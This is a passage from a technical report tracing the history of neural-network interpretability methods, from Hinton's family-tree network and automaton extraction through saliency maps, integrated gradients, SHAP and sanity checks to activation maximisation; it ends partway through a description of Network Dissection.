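# How interpretability methods for neural networks have replaced one another, and what the record suggests about future progress

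## What interpretability methods try to explain, and how the work began

Interpretability research on neural networks tries to establish what a trained network has learned and how it gets from an input to an output. This research is needed because engineers write a training procedure, which then sets millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, people therefore decide how a model learns but not what it learns. Alan Turing expected this in 1950, when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" (quoted in Bau, 2024, *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*).

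Since 2013, researchers have several times changed their main method of looking inside neural networks. They began with maps of which pixels mattered to an image classifier, and by 2026 some were training language models to describe another model's internal states in sentences.

### A network small enough to read

Take a network that receives the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and should output the strength of the edge between them. Two hidden neurons and one output are enough:

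$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

A *neuron*, or unit, multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function (here, one that turns negative sums into zero). The weights into $h_1$ are $+1$ and $-1$, and those into $h_2$ are $-1$ and $+1$. For pixels of brightness 0.9 and 0.2, the network computes $h_1 = 0.7$, $h_2 = 0$ and $y = 0.7$. These computed numbers, called *activations*, change with the input, while the weights are fixed after training. Neurons side by side form a *layer*, and the layers between input and output are called "hidden".

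A *gradient* measures how fast one number changes when another changes slightly. At the input above, raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises $y$ by 0.01, and raising $x_2$ by 0.01 lowers it by the same amount, so the gradient of $y$ is $(1, -1)$. Swapping the two pixels changes the gradient to $(-1, 1)$. A gradient describes the network's behavior near one input and can be quite inaccurate elsewhere.

Training also uses gradients, but of the error with respect to the weights. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes back-propagation, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between actual and desired outputs. In the simplest version, each weight changes by $\Delta w = -\varepsilon\, \partial E / \partial w$, where $E$ is the total error and $\varepsilon$ is a small step size.

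Modern language models are mostly transformers, and a transformer has one feature that makes it easier to study than its size suggests. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps, for each token, a running vector called the *residual stream*. Every layer adds to that vector twice. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a larger relative of the edge network above, processes each token on its own. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write layer $\ell$ as

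$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \Big( \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k) \Big)$$

So the residual stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. A researcher can ask what each component contributed, or can read the running total at an intermediate layer and change it. But no operation in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so there is no particular reason to expect coordinate 517 to stand for anything. Any recognisable property of the text that the stream carries may lie along a direction that mixes hundreds of coordinates.

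### What goes in, what comes out, and whether to believe it

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises an AI system's computations in terms people can understand. These methods usually take a trained network and some examples to run through it. They often also use the network's activations or gradients, and sometimes labels that people have attached to the examples. The definition has to be broad because a method's output may be a heat map over an image, an accuracy score, a diagram of how a few components connect or an English sentence.

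The methods also explain different things. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, separate work that explains why a model gave a particular output from work on the model's internals. They divide the second kind into work on what the network represents and work on what operations it performs on those representations. A method can explain one of these well without explaining the others. For example, knowing that $x_1$ mattered to the edge network at some input does not show that $h_1$ computes a difference.

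*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network computes. Suppose someone tests the edge network only on pairs with a bright left pixel and a dark right one, and concludes that it detects brightness on the left. This explanation is plausible and fits every case tried, but it fails on the pair (0.9, 0.9), where the left pixel is bright and the output is zero. The explanation that the network measures contrast is faithful because it describes what the equations compute, so it holds for every pair.

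Anyone can check this against the equations when the network has only three neurons. Nobody has a large model's equations in readable form, which is why researchers wanted a method, so they have to check its results indirectly. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often validate methods by whether the results look plausible, a test that "brightness on the left" passed.

### New families, variants and revivals

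Whether a field keeps producing new methods depends a good deal on what counts as new. A baker can check whether a cake is done by pushing in a wooden skewer and seeing if it comes out clean. Switching to a thin steel skewer gives a *variant*, which improves the technique but keeps the same question and basic operation. Measuring the temperature at the centre of the cake belongs to a different *method family*, a group of techniques that use the same basic operation to answer the same kind of question. If bakers give up skewers for thermometers and many go back to skewers years later, that is a *revival*, the return to wide use of a method that had lost attention.

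A *turnover* is a change in which family receives most of a research community's attention. The family that gains attention can be a revived one, and a new family causes no turnover if few people take it up. Anyone who counts turnovers needs explicit rules for borderline cases, some of which come from work done before deep learning.

### Readable units and hidden directions

The researchers who popularized back-propagation looked inside their networks from the start. According to Bau, they examined the weights of a network trained to tell symmetric rows of pixels from asymmetric ones, and concluded that it had learned a correct algorithm they could follow.

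*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) provides a richer case. Hinton used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in total. Twelve relationships, such as father and aunt, gave 104 facts about them. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to activate the output unit for the right relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about similarities between people. The 24 person units fed into only six hidden units, and Hinton wanted to know what those six represented after training.

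Hinton drew diagrams of the weights from all 24 people to each unit and examined them. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 tracked generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and unit 6 tracked the branch of the family. None of these properties appeared in the training facts. No unit encoded the person's sex. Hinton's explanation was that each relationship term already fixes the sex of the answer, so the sex of the first person adds nothing. Consistent with this, one of the six units that encoded relationships predicted the sex of the answer. Hinton trained the network twice on 100 of the facts, from different random starting weights, and tested it on the remaining four. It got all four right in one run and three in the other.

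This readability came partly from how Hinton trained the network. After every update he shrank each weight by 0.2% to make the weights easier to interpret, so that the size a weight kept showed how much it helped to reduce the error. Later researchers have also altered training to make networks easier to interpret. The shrinkage had a drawback, since it sometimes led two units to share one job at half strength each. Hinton was also careful about labelling units. One can list the people for whom a unit is active without claiming that it *means* "old". Decades later, researchers similarly described neurons by the images that excite them most.

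Readable units were never guaranteed, though. In a chapter on distributed representations, Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart (1986) described networks in which a pattern over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps to represent many entities. This idea is a precursor of the *polysemantic neuron*, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things. The two ideas differ slightly, because a unit that responds to many people may still sort them by one sensible property, as the generation unit did.

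If single units are the wrong place to look, one can look for directions in the space of unit activations. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, argued against a feeling among researchers that "distributed" entailed "unanalyzable". Elman trained a recurrent network, which feeds its hidden state back in at the next step, to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial grammar with subject-verb agreement and nested relative clauses. The hidden state had 70 units, and Elman saw no guarantee that the interesting dimensions would line up with any of them.

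So Elman applied principal component analysis, which rotates the axes of a cloud of points so that the first captures the most variation, the second the next most, and so on. The second component marked whether the main subject was singular or plural. As the network read "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy", its internal states differed along this component throughout the identical relative clause. They converged at the main verb, when the subject's number no longer mattered for predicting the next word. Other components separated subjects from objects and marked how deeply a clause was nested, though the encoding of depth degraded after about three levels.

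This is very close to the later idea of a *feature* as a direction in activation space. Elman's plots show that activation along a direction varies with grammatical number, and the timing makes it likely that the network used that direction. But the plots alone can't confirm this, a weakness that later work had to address. Confirming it would require changing the activation along that direction and seeing whether the predicted verb changes.

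### Extracting a whole machine

A third line of work tried to explain the entire procedure a network follows. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and moves between states by rule. Two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", are enough to check whether a string contains an even number of 1s. In 1991, Giles, Miller and colleagues trained recurrent networks to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s, then tried to recover automata from them (*Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*). Christian Omlin worked with Giles on the same programme.

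Their procedure cuts each neuron's range, from 0 to 1, into $q$ equal parts. With $N$ neurons, this divides the space of hidden states into $q^N$ cells, so six neurons and $q = 2$ give 64 cells. They feed in symbols, record which cell leads to which, treat each visited cell as a state, and merge redundant states with a standard algorithm. Different values of $q$ can give different automata, and the researchers prefer a small one that keeps reappearing across runs and settings.

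For the main test, a program generated a random ten-state grammar, which the researchers did not look at. They trained four networks on 1,000 strings, and three converged. One ten-state automaton appeared repeatedly, while the alternatives all differed from one another and were mostly very large. The researchers guessed that the ten-state automaton was correct, and confirmed this by checking the grammar the program had generated.

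The trained networks still made a few mistakes, usually on less than 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, while the extracted automaton made none. Giles and colleagues reasonably presented this as a success, since they wanted the grammar. As an explanation of the *network*, though, the automaton is slightly wrong, because it differs from the network on exactly the strings the network gets wrong. It therefore can't help anyone predict when the network will fail. Picking the smallest recurring candidate also favours a simple rule over whatever the network does in edge cases.

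Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1993) raised a more basic objection. Extraction treats all hidden states in one cell as the same state. If the network is sensitive to initial conditions, two nearly identical states can drift apart as more symbols arrive, and a coarse measurement will miss the difference between them. The extracted finite-state description may then be an artefact of the measurement. Kolen's argument does not show that any particular automaton was spurious, and the recovered ten-state grammar plainly was not. But that grammar could be checked against a known answer, which is not possible in most uses of interpretability methods.

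The technique continued on a smaller scale. *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2004) still describes the existing methods as resting on the hypothesis that hidden states cluster. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, including Giles, returned to automata and second-order recurrent networks. Giles, a founder of the method, was coming back to it after 25 years, which does not meet the definition of a revival as a return to wide use.

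### Sensitivity, and the problem of dating an idea

Early researchers also had the means to ask how much each part of a network mattered to its result. Among the tools of the time Elman lists contribution analysis, which Sanger published in 1989. The more consequential tool was already inside the training procedure. To compute how the weights should change, back-propagation first works out how the error would change with the *activation* of each unit. In Hinton's notation, with $x_j$ the total input to unit $j$ and $y_i$ the activation of a unit $i$ in the layer below,

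$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial y_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial E}{\partial x_j}\, w_{ji}$$

Carrying backpropagation one layer further down, to the inputs, gives the sensitivity of the error to each input. Early saliency maps display the same quantity, but with the output for one class in place of the error. Hinton used backpropagated derivatives to train the network, and examined its weights to understand it.

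It is hard to say when some of these methods began. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned patterns, directly to the sparse coding of the 1990s. Of *circuits*, subsets of a network's parts said to carry out a specific computation, they say only that the work resonates with automata extraction. The number of families that count as new depends on how one treats descent from earlier work and resemblance to it. It also depends on whether a family begins when someone first performs the operation or when a community takes it up.

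Deep networks became the centre of machine learning after 2012, when an image classifier called AlexNet beat its competitors by a wide margin, and many more people began trying to understand how they worked internally. This report covers how often new interpretability methods have appeared since then and why researchers left one family of methods for another. Both matter to anyone who wants to use the past rate as a *base rate*, a starting point for forecasting whether better methods will come for reading high-level concepts such as deception or goals.

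## Saliency maps and feature attribution

A *saliency map* gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much that part mattered to the output. The most direct way to get these scores is to cover part of the input and see what changes. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus did this with photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They moved a small grey square across a photograph, ran the classifier again at every position, and plotted how far the score for the correct class fell. The score for "Pomeranian" depended very strongly on the dog's face. Bau points out in *Salience Maps* (2024) that this method takes hundreds of runs per image, and that the grey square is an arbitrary choice, since a blur or a circle would work equally well.

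### One backward pass

A month later, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed a score for every pixel at once. Their classifier was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. They had trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet to compute a score for each of 1,000 classes.

They started from a case where the answer is obvious. If the score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, then the size of each weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network does not compute a weighted sum, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

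$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

So the gradient at that image takes the place of the weights. The procedure is short:

1. Run $I_0$ through the network and pick a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Back-propagate from that score down to the pixels, leaving the network's weights alone. This gives three derivatives per pixel, one for each colour channel.
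3. Drop the signs and keep the largest of the three, $M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$.
4. Display $M$ as an image.

For the edge network described earlier, the gradient at (0.9, 0.2) is $(1, -1)$, so both pixels get a score of 1.

Simonyan and colleagues turned their maps into boxes around objects and entered them in ImageNet's 2013 localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4% with five guesses per image, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained without object positions. The result shows that the maps tend to fall on the object, but it is weaker evidence that they identify what the classifier relied on, because a classifier may also use the background.

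They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had applied a similar technique to Bayesian classification in 2010.

### What the successors repaired

A gradient describes what would change the score, and one may instead want to divide up the score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed a way to do that. Their method treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back layer by layer, keeping the total constant. Neuron $k$ hands each neuron $i$ below it a share in proportion to what $i$ had contributed:

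$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight from $i$ to $k$. In the edge network at (0.9, 0.2), the whole output of 0.7 goes back to $h_1$. That neuron received $0.9$ from the first pixel and $-0.2$ from the second, so the pixels get relevances of $0.9$ and $-0.2$, which add up to 0.7. The formula fails when the denominator is zero, as it is for two equally bright pixels. In practice people add a small stabilising term, as in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applied relevance propagation to tissue images.

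Relevance propagation needs access to the network's weights. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only the ability to run the model, so it works on any classifier. It cuts an image into patches of similar pixels, or a text into words, and switches off random subsets of them. It then fits a simple linear model $g$ to the classifier's answers by minimising

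$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $z'$ lists which pieces are on, $z$ is the altered input and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to samples close to the original. A cap on the number of pieces that $g$ may use keeps the explanation short.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation for one post put weight on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The attribution method had found a defect that the accuracy figure didn't show. But LIME was slow on large networks, taking around ten minutes to explain one prediction by Google's Inception image classifier. The features it uses can also be unsuitable for explaining a prediction.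 For example, a list of present and absent image patches can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, addressed a different fault. In a picture with a cat and a dog, the pixel-level gradient maps for "cat" and for "dog" looked nearly identical. Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, where each feature map $A^k$ records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. It averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions of each map, uses those averages as weights, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

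$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

On the same network, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM had a localisation error of 56.5% with one guess, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients. An earlier method, CAM, did about as well but required changing the architecture and retraining, which lowered classification accuracy by about three percentage points. Grad-CAM's map is coarse and may be only 14 by 14 cells, so it can show where a cat is without showing which details led the network to choose "tiger cat".

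### A zero gradient where the input matters

*Integrated gradients*, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with saturation: once a score has levelled off, its gradient is zero, however much the input did to raise it. A two-input version of their own example shows the problem:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

This function rises with $x_1 + x_2$ until the sum reaches 1, and then stays flat. At the input (0.9, 0.3) the sum is 1.2, so the output is 1 and the gradient is $(0, 0)$. A gradient map would be blank, even though setting $x_1$ to zero cuts the output to 0.3 and setting $x_2$ to zero cuts it to 0.9.

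Integrated gradients compares the input $x$ with a *baseline* $x'$ that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line between them:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With the baseline at (0, 0), the points on the line are $(0.9\alpha,\ 0.3\alpha)$ and their sum is $1.2\alpha$. As long as $\alpha < 5/6$ the sum is below 1 and both derivatives equal 1. After that both are zero. Each integral is therefore $5/6$, and

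$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 0.9 \times \tfrac{5}{6} = 0.75, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 0.3 \times \tfrac{5}{6} = 0.25$$

The two attributions sum to 1, the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. This property, called *completeness*, always holds for integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues also showed that relevance propagation can produce different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, because it depends on a network's internal structure, while integrated gradients depends only on the function.

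SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also satisfies completeness but divides the credit differently. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for sharing a payoff among players who cooperate. For a set $F$ of inputs,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

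where $f(S)$ is the output the model would be expected to give if one knew only the inputs in $S$. This amounts to revealing the inputs one at a time, noting how much each changes the output, and averaging over every order. In the example above, with an unknown input set to zero, $x_1$ adds 0.9 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, for an average of 0.8. The average for $x_2$ is 0.2. Integrated gradients gave 0.75 and 0.25, and nothing in the function settles which answer is right. Sundararajan and colleagues found a starker disagreement for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the Shapley rule splits it evenly, and they called the choice "somewhat subjective".

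Lundberg and Lee showed that six earlier methods, including LIME and relevance propagation, all explain a prediction as a sum of contributions. Only one choice of contributions, the Shapley values, satisfies three properties they wanted such explanations to have. LIME's contributions lacked these properties because Ribeiro and colleagues chose its sample weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee derived weights that make the same regression return Shapley values. But computing Shapley values exactly involves every subset of the inputs, and 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets, so in practice their method, SHAP, relies on sampling or other approximations.

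Gradient maps were still speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that a pixel's derivative can change sharply between two images that look the same to a person. They added random noise to the image, computed a map, repeated this about 50 times and averaged the maps. They had no correct maps to compare with, so they judged the results by eye, partly on a random sample of 200 images. They acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect the network, in which case smoothing would hide real information. They also warned that methods that multiply the gradient by the input can never highlight a black ball on a white background if black is encoded as zero.

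### Randomising the network

By 2017 researchers had many ways to draw a saliency map and mostly chose between them by how the maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that a map should at least change when the network does. Been Kim worked on both this paper and SmoothGrad.

In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, starting at the output and working down, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. Inception took 17 stages. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about what a "0" looks like, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

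| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changed | Map changed |
| SmoothGrad | Map changed, leaving a noisy outline | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and broke up |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Signs scrambled, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the digit stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but still marked most of the digit |
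| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Not separately described |

*Guided backpropagation* is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values as it works back through the network. It produced some of the sharpest pictures, but they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no neural network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, failed in the same way.

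Integrated gradients had a mixed result because the method multiplies by the input (minus the baseline). If the input is a white digit on black, even random numbers multiplied by it look like the digit. But when signs were counted, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, a change that a person looking at the picture would have missed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as passing fully.

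People sometimes overstate the result. Bau's course notes describe gradient-based maps of scrambled networks as nearly indistinguishable from those of accurate ones, which is true of guided backpropagation but not of the plain gradient. The experiments also left out LIME and SHAP. But passing the weight test doesn't prove much, because a map can change with the weights and still mislead about what they compute. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Researchers have since used random networks to test other interpretability methods, including sparse dictionaries.

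### What a complete attribution cannot settle

Integrated gradients and SHAP had the best theoretical support, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) derives an impossibility theorem from the properties that provided that support. The theorem covers every method that is complete and *linear*. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own.

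Suppose two models, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = \min(3x,\ 2 - x)$, each take a single input. Both output 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$, so by completeness the attribution is 1 for both. But raising $x$ slightly above 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$. The attribution alone can't distinguish the two models, but the gradient at $x = 1$ can, because it is $+1$ for $f$ and $-1$ for $g$.

The general theorem has two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around the example, and the baseline includes something outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with a simple piecewise-linear shape elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Under these assumptions, any test that uses only the attribution to choose between two local behaviours satisfies

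$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

and random guessing already achieves equality. If a test catches 90% of the cases where the model depends on a feature, there are models without that dependence that it will wrongly flag at least 90% of the time.

This rules out two common readings: that a positive attribution means raising the feature raises the output, and that a zero attribution means the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival. The theorem shows that the Shapley values alone could not support this conclusion, though it may still be true.

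A worst case over all possible models might be rare among trained ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on the three image datasets. The image result deserves less weight because the experiments changed one pixel at a time, while people who read a heat map look at regions.

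Despite the theorem, all the common methods work on linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input. Researchers can also skip attribution and query the model repeatedly. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of real dependences with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach does not scale to whole images.

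### The defence of attribution

One defence of complete methods is that they were built for a different purpose. Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended completeness for cases where the score's numeric value matters, such as breaking down an insurance premium by cause. The theorem does not rule out that use. But many users want to predict what would happen if a customer changed something, and a breakdown relative to a baseline does not provide that prediction.

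Critics found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is the only method with certain properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then proved that it is the only method satisfying each of four different sets of axioms. One set includes completeness and linearity, the two properties behind the impossibility theorem, so the work strengthens the case that the method is principled but doesn't make it any better at predicting a model's behaviour.

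*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers a more constructive reply. It objects that the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns complicated models, and proves that attribution to single inputs fails even for very simple functions when inputs are correlated. It then shows that attribution can succeed for *groups* of inputs. This keeps feature attribution but no longer scores inputs one at a time. Correlation remains a problem for single inputs, as *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows with a machine-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

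Adebayo and colleagues hoped their sanity checks would lead to better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". The checks did improve evaluation to some extent. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the weight test as a routine check on a new kind of saliency map.

### Still in use

Attribution is still used in practice. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) reports that industry mainly explains models after training, including in insurance and lending, because few companies can build competitive models that are interpretable by design. It also describes the use of attribution in drug discovery, where researchers can use it to choose which stretch of a genome to study and then test that choice with a laboratory experiment. This is much safer than acting on the attribution directly. Researchers are also still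 developing the methods. *AdaptGrad* (2024), for example, modifies SmoothGrad to remove noise that the smoothing introduces.

In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still call attribution methods "widely used for explanation and debugging". They recommend the methods for triage and initial audits, but not for learning how a model computes its answer. They add that researchers now apply the same calculations to a network's internal features instead of its inputs. In 2026, researchers also found a new use for relevance propagation in work on reading activations as words.

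The rise of attribution methods is easier to date than their decline. The gradient method goes back at least to 2010, and researchers applied it to deep image classifiers in December 2013. LIME, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, SHAP and SmoothGrad all appeared between February 2016 and June 2017, so research attention most likely peaked between 2016 and 2018, though the number of new methods is only a rough measure of how many researchers were working on them. Attention declined after 2018, mainly among people who study networks' internals, many of whom turned to circuits from 2020. Barez and colleagues' main account of attribution now takes up two paragraphs of a very long survey. Newer methods replaced attribution in that community, but banks, insurers and laboratories kept using it, partly because a circuit does not provide a score for each line of a loan application.

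## Pictures of what neurons respond to, and directions that stand for concepts

A saliency map can show that a dog's face is important to the score for "Pomeranian", but it doesn't show what the thousands of units between the pixels and the score respond to. To find out, researchers took the same kind of gradient for a single unit's activation instead of the score, and used it to change the image.

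### The input that excites a unit most

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, called this *activation maximisation* and wrote it as an optimisation problem. With the trained weights $\theta$ held fixed, one looks for the input $x$ that gives unit $i$ in layer $j$ its highest activation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

The condition $\|x\| = \rho$ fixes the overall size of the input, since otherwise one could often raise the activation just by making every pixel more extreme. The search works as follows:

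1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to every pixel.
3. Move the pixels a small step along the gradient, then rescale the image to the average size of the training images.
4. Repeat until the activation stops rising, and display the image.

For the unit $h_1$ in the edge network, with $\rho = 1$, the answer is $(0.71, -0.71)$. This is proportional to the unit's weights, as it always is in a first layer. The second value is a negative brightness, which no photograph has. Erhan and colleagues allowed such values because forcing the pixels into the normal range gave worse results. The network's output $y = h_1 + h_2$ has two equally good answers, $(0.71, -0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$, and which one the search finds depends on its random starting point. Someone who saw only the first would again conclude that the network detects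 brightness on the left.

Erhan and colleagues therefore tried nine random starting points per unit, on networks trained on handwritten digits or on photograph patches of 12 by 12 pixels. To their surprise, most starting points led to roughly the same image. This did not hold for patches of 20 by 20 pixels.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus found the nine photographs that activated each feature map most. They set all other activations in the layer to zero and ran the layers in reverse to recover the part of each photograph that had caused the activation. One set of nine photographs seemed to have nothing in common until the reconstructions showed that the feature map was responding to grass in the background. Second-layer maps responded to corners and coloured edges, fourth-layer maps to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer maps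 to whole objects.

These pictures also helped improve AlexNet. They showed that the filters in its first two layers missed a middle range of detail and sampled the image too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus made the first filters 7 pixels wide instead of 11 and moved them 2 pixels at a time instead of 4, which made the classifier more accurate.

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, returned to synthetic images with much deeper networks. They started from noise and adjusted the image to raise the network's score for a class such as "banana". This worked well only when they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Their images of dumbbells included a weightlifter's arm, perhaps because the network had never seen a dumbbell without one. They also started from photographs and amplified whatever a chosen layer already responded to, a technique now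 known as DeepDream. Its objective is the sum of squared activations $\sum_i a_i^2$, whose gradient is $2\sum_i a_i \nabla a_i$. Units that are already active therefore have the most influence on the next step, so a cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes a detailed bird.

Without some constraint, the search mostly produces fine-grained noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, thought this noise closely related to adversarial examples, inputs with often invisible changes that make a classifier go wrong. Much of the work after 2009 went into *regularisers*, which push the search towards natural-looking images. The simplest subtract a penalty:

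$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the unit's activation, $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty removes noise but also discourages edges. Other regularisers shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) restricts the search to images that a second network, the generator, can produce. These images look almost real, but it is hard to tell which details come from the unit and which from the generator.

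Olah and colleagues also generated several images per unit, adding a term to the objective that favours differences between them. For one unit, a single image showed two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that it responded to fur texture instead. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

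Their main argument for synthetic images was that optimisation separates the causes of an activation from whatever merely accompanies them. A photograph that shows a dog's eyes nearly always shows the rest of its face too, while a synthetic image need only contain what activates the unit.

### Matching units to labelled regions

Somebody still had to look at each image and name what it showed. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step. They assembled images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and so on, mostly pixel by pixel, and tested every unit against 1,197 concepts. For unit $k$ and concept $c$:

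1. Run every image through the network and record where in the image the unit is active.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge the activation map to the size of the image, and mark the region $M_k(x)$ above the threshold.
4. Compare it with the region $L_c(x)$ that people labelled as $c$, by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together:

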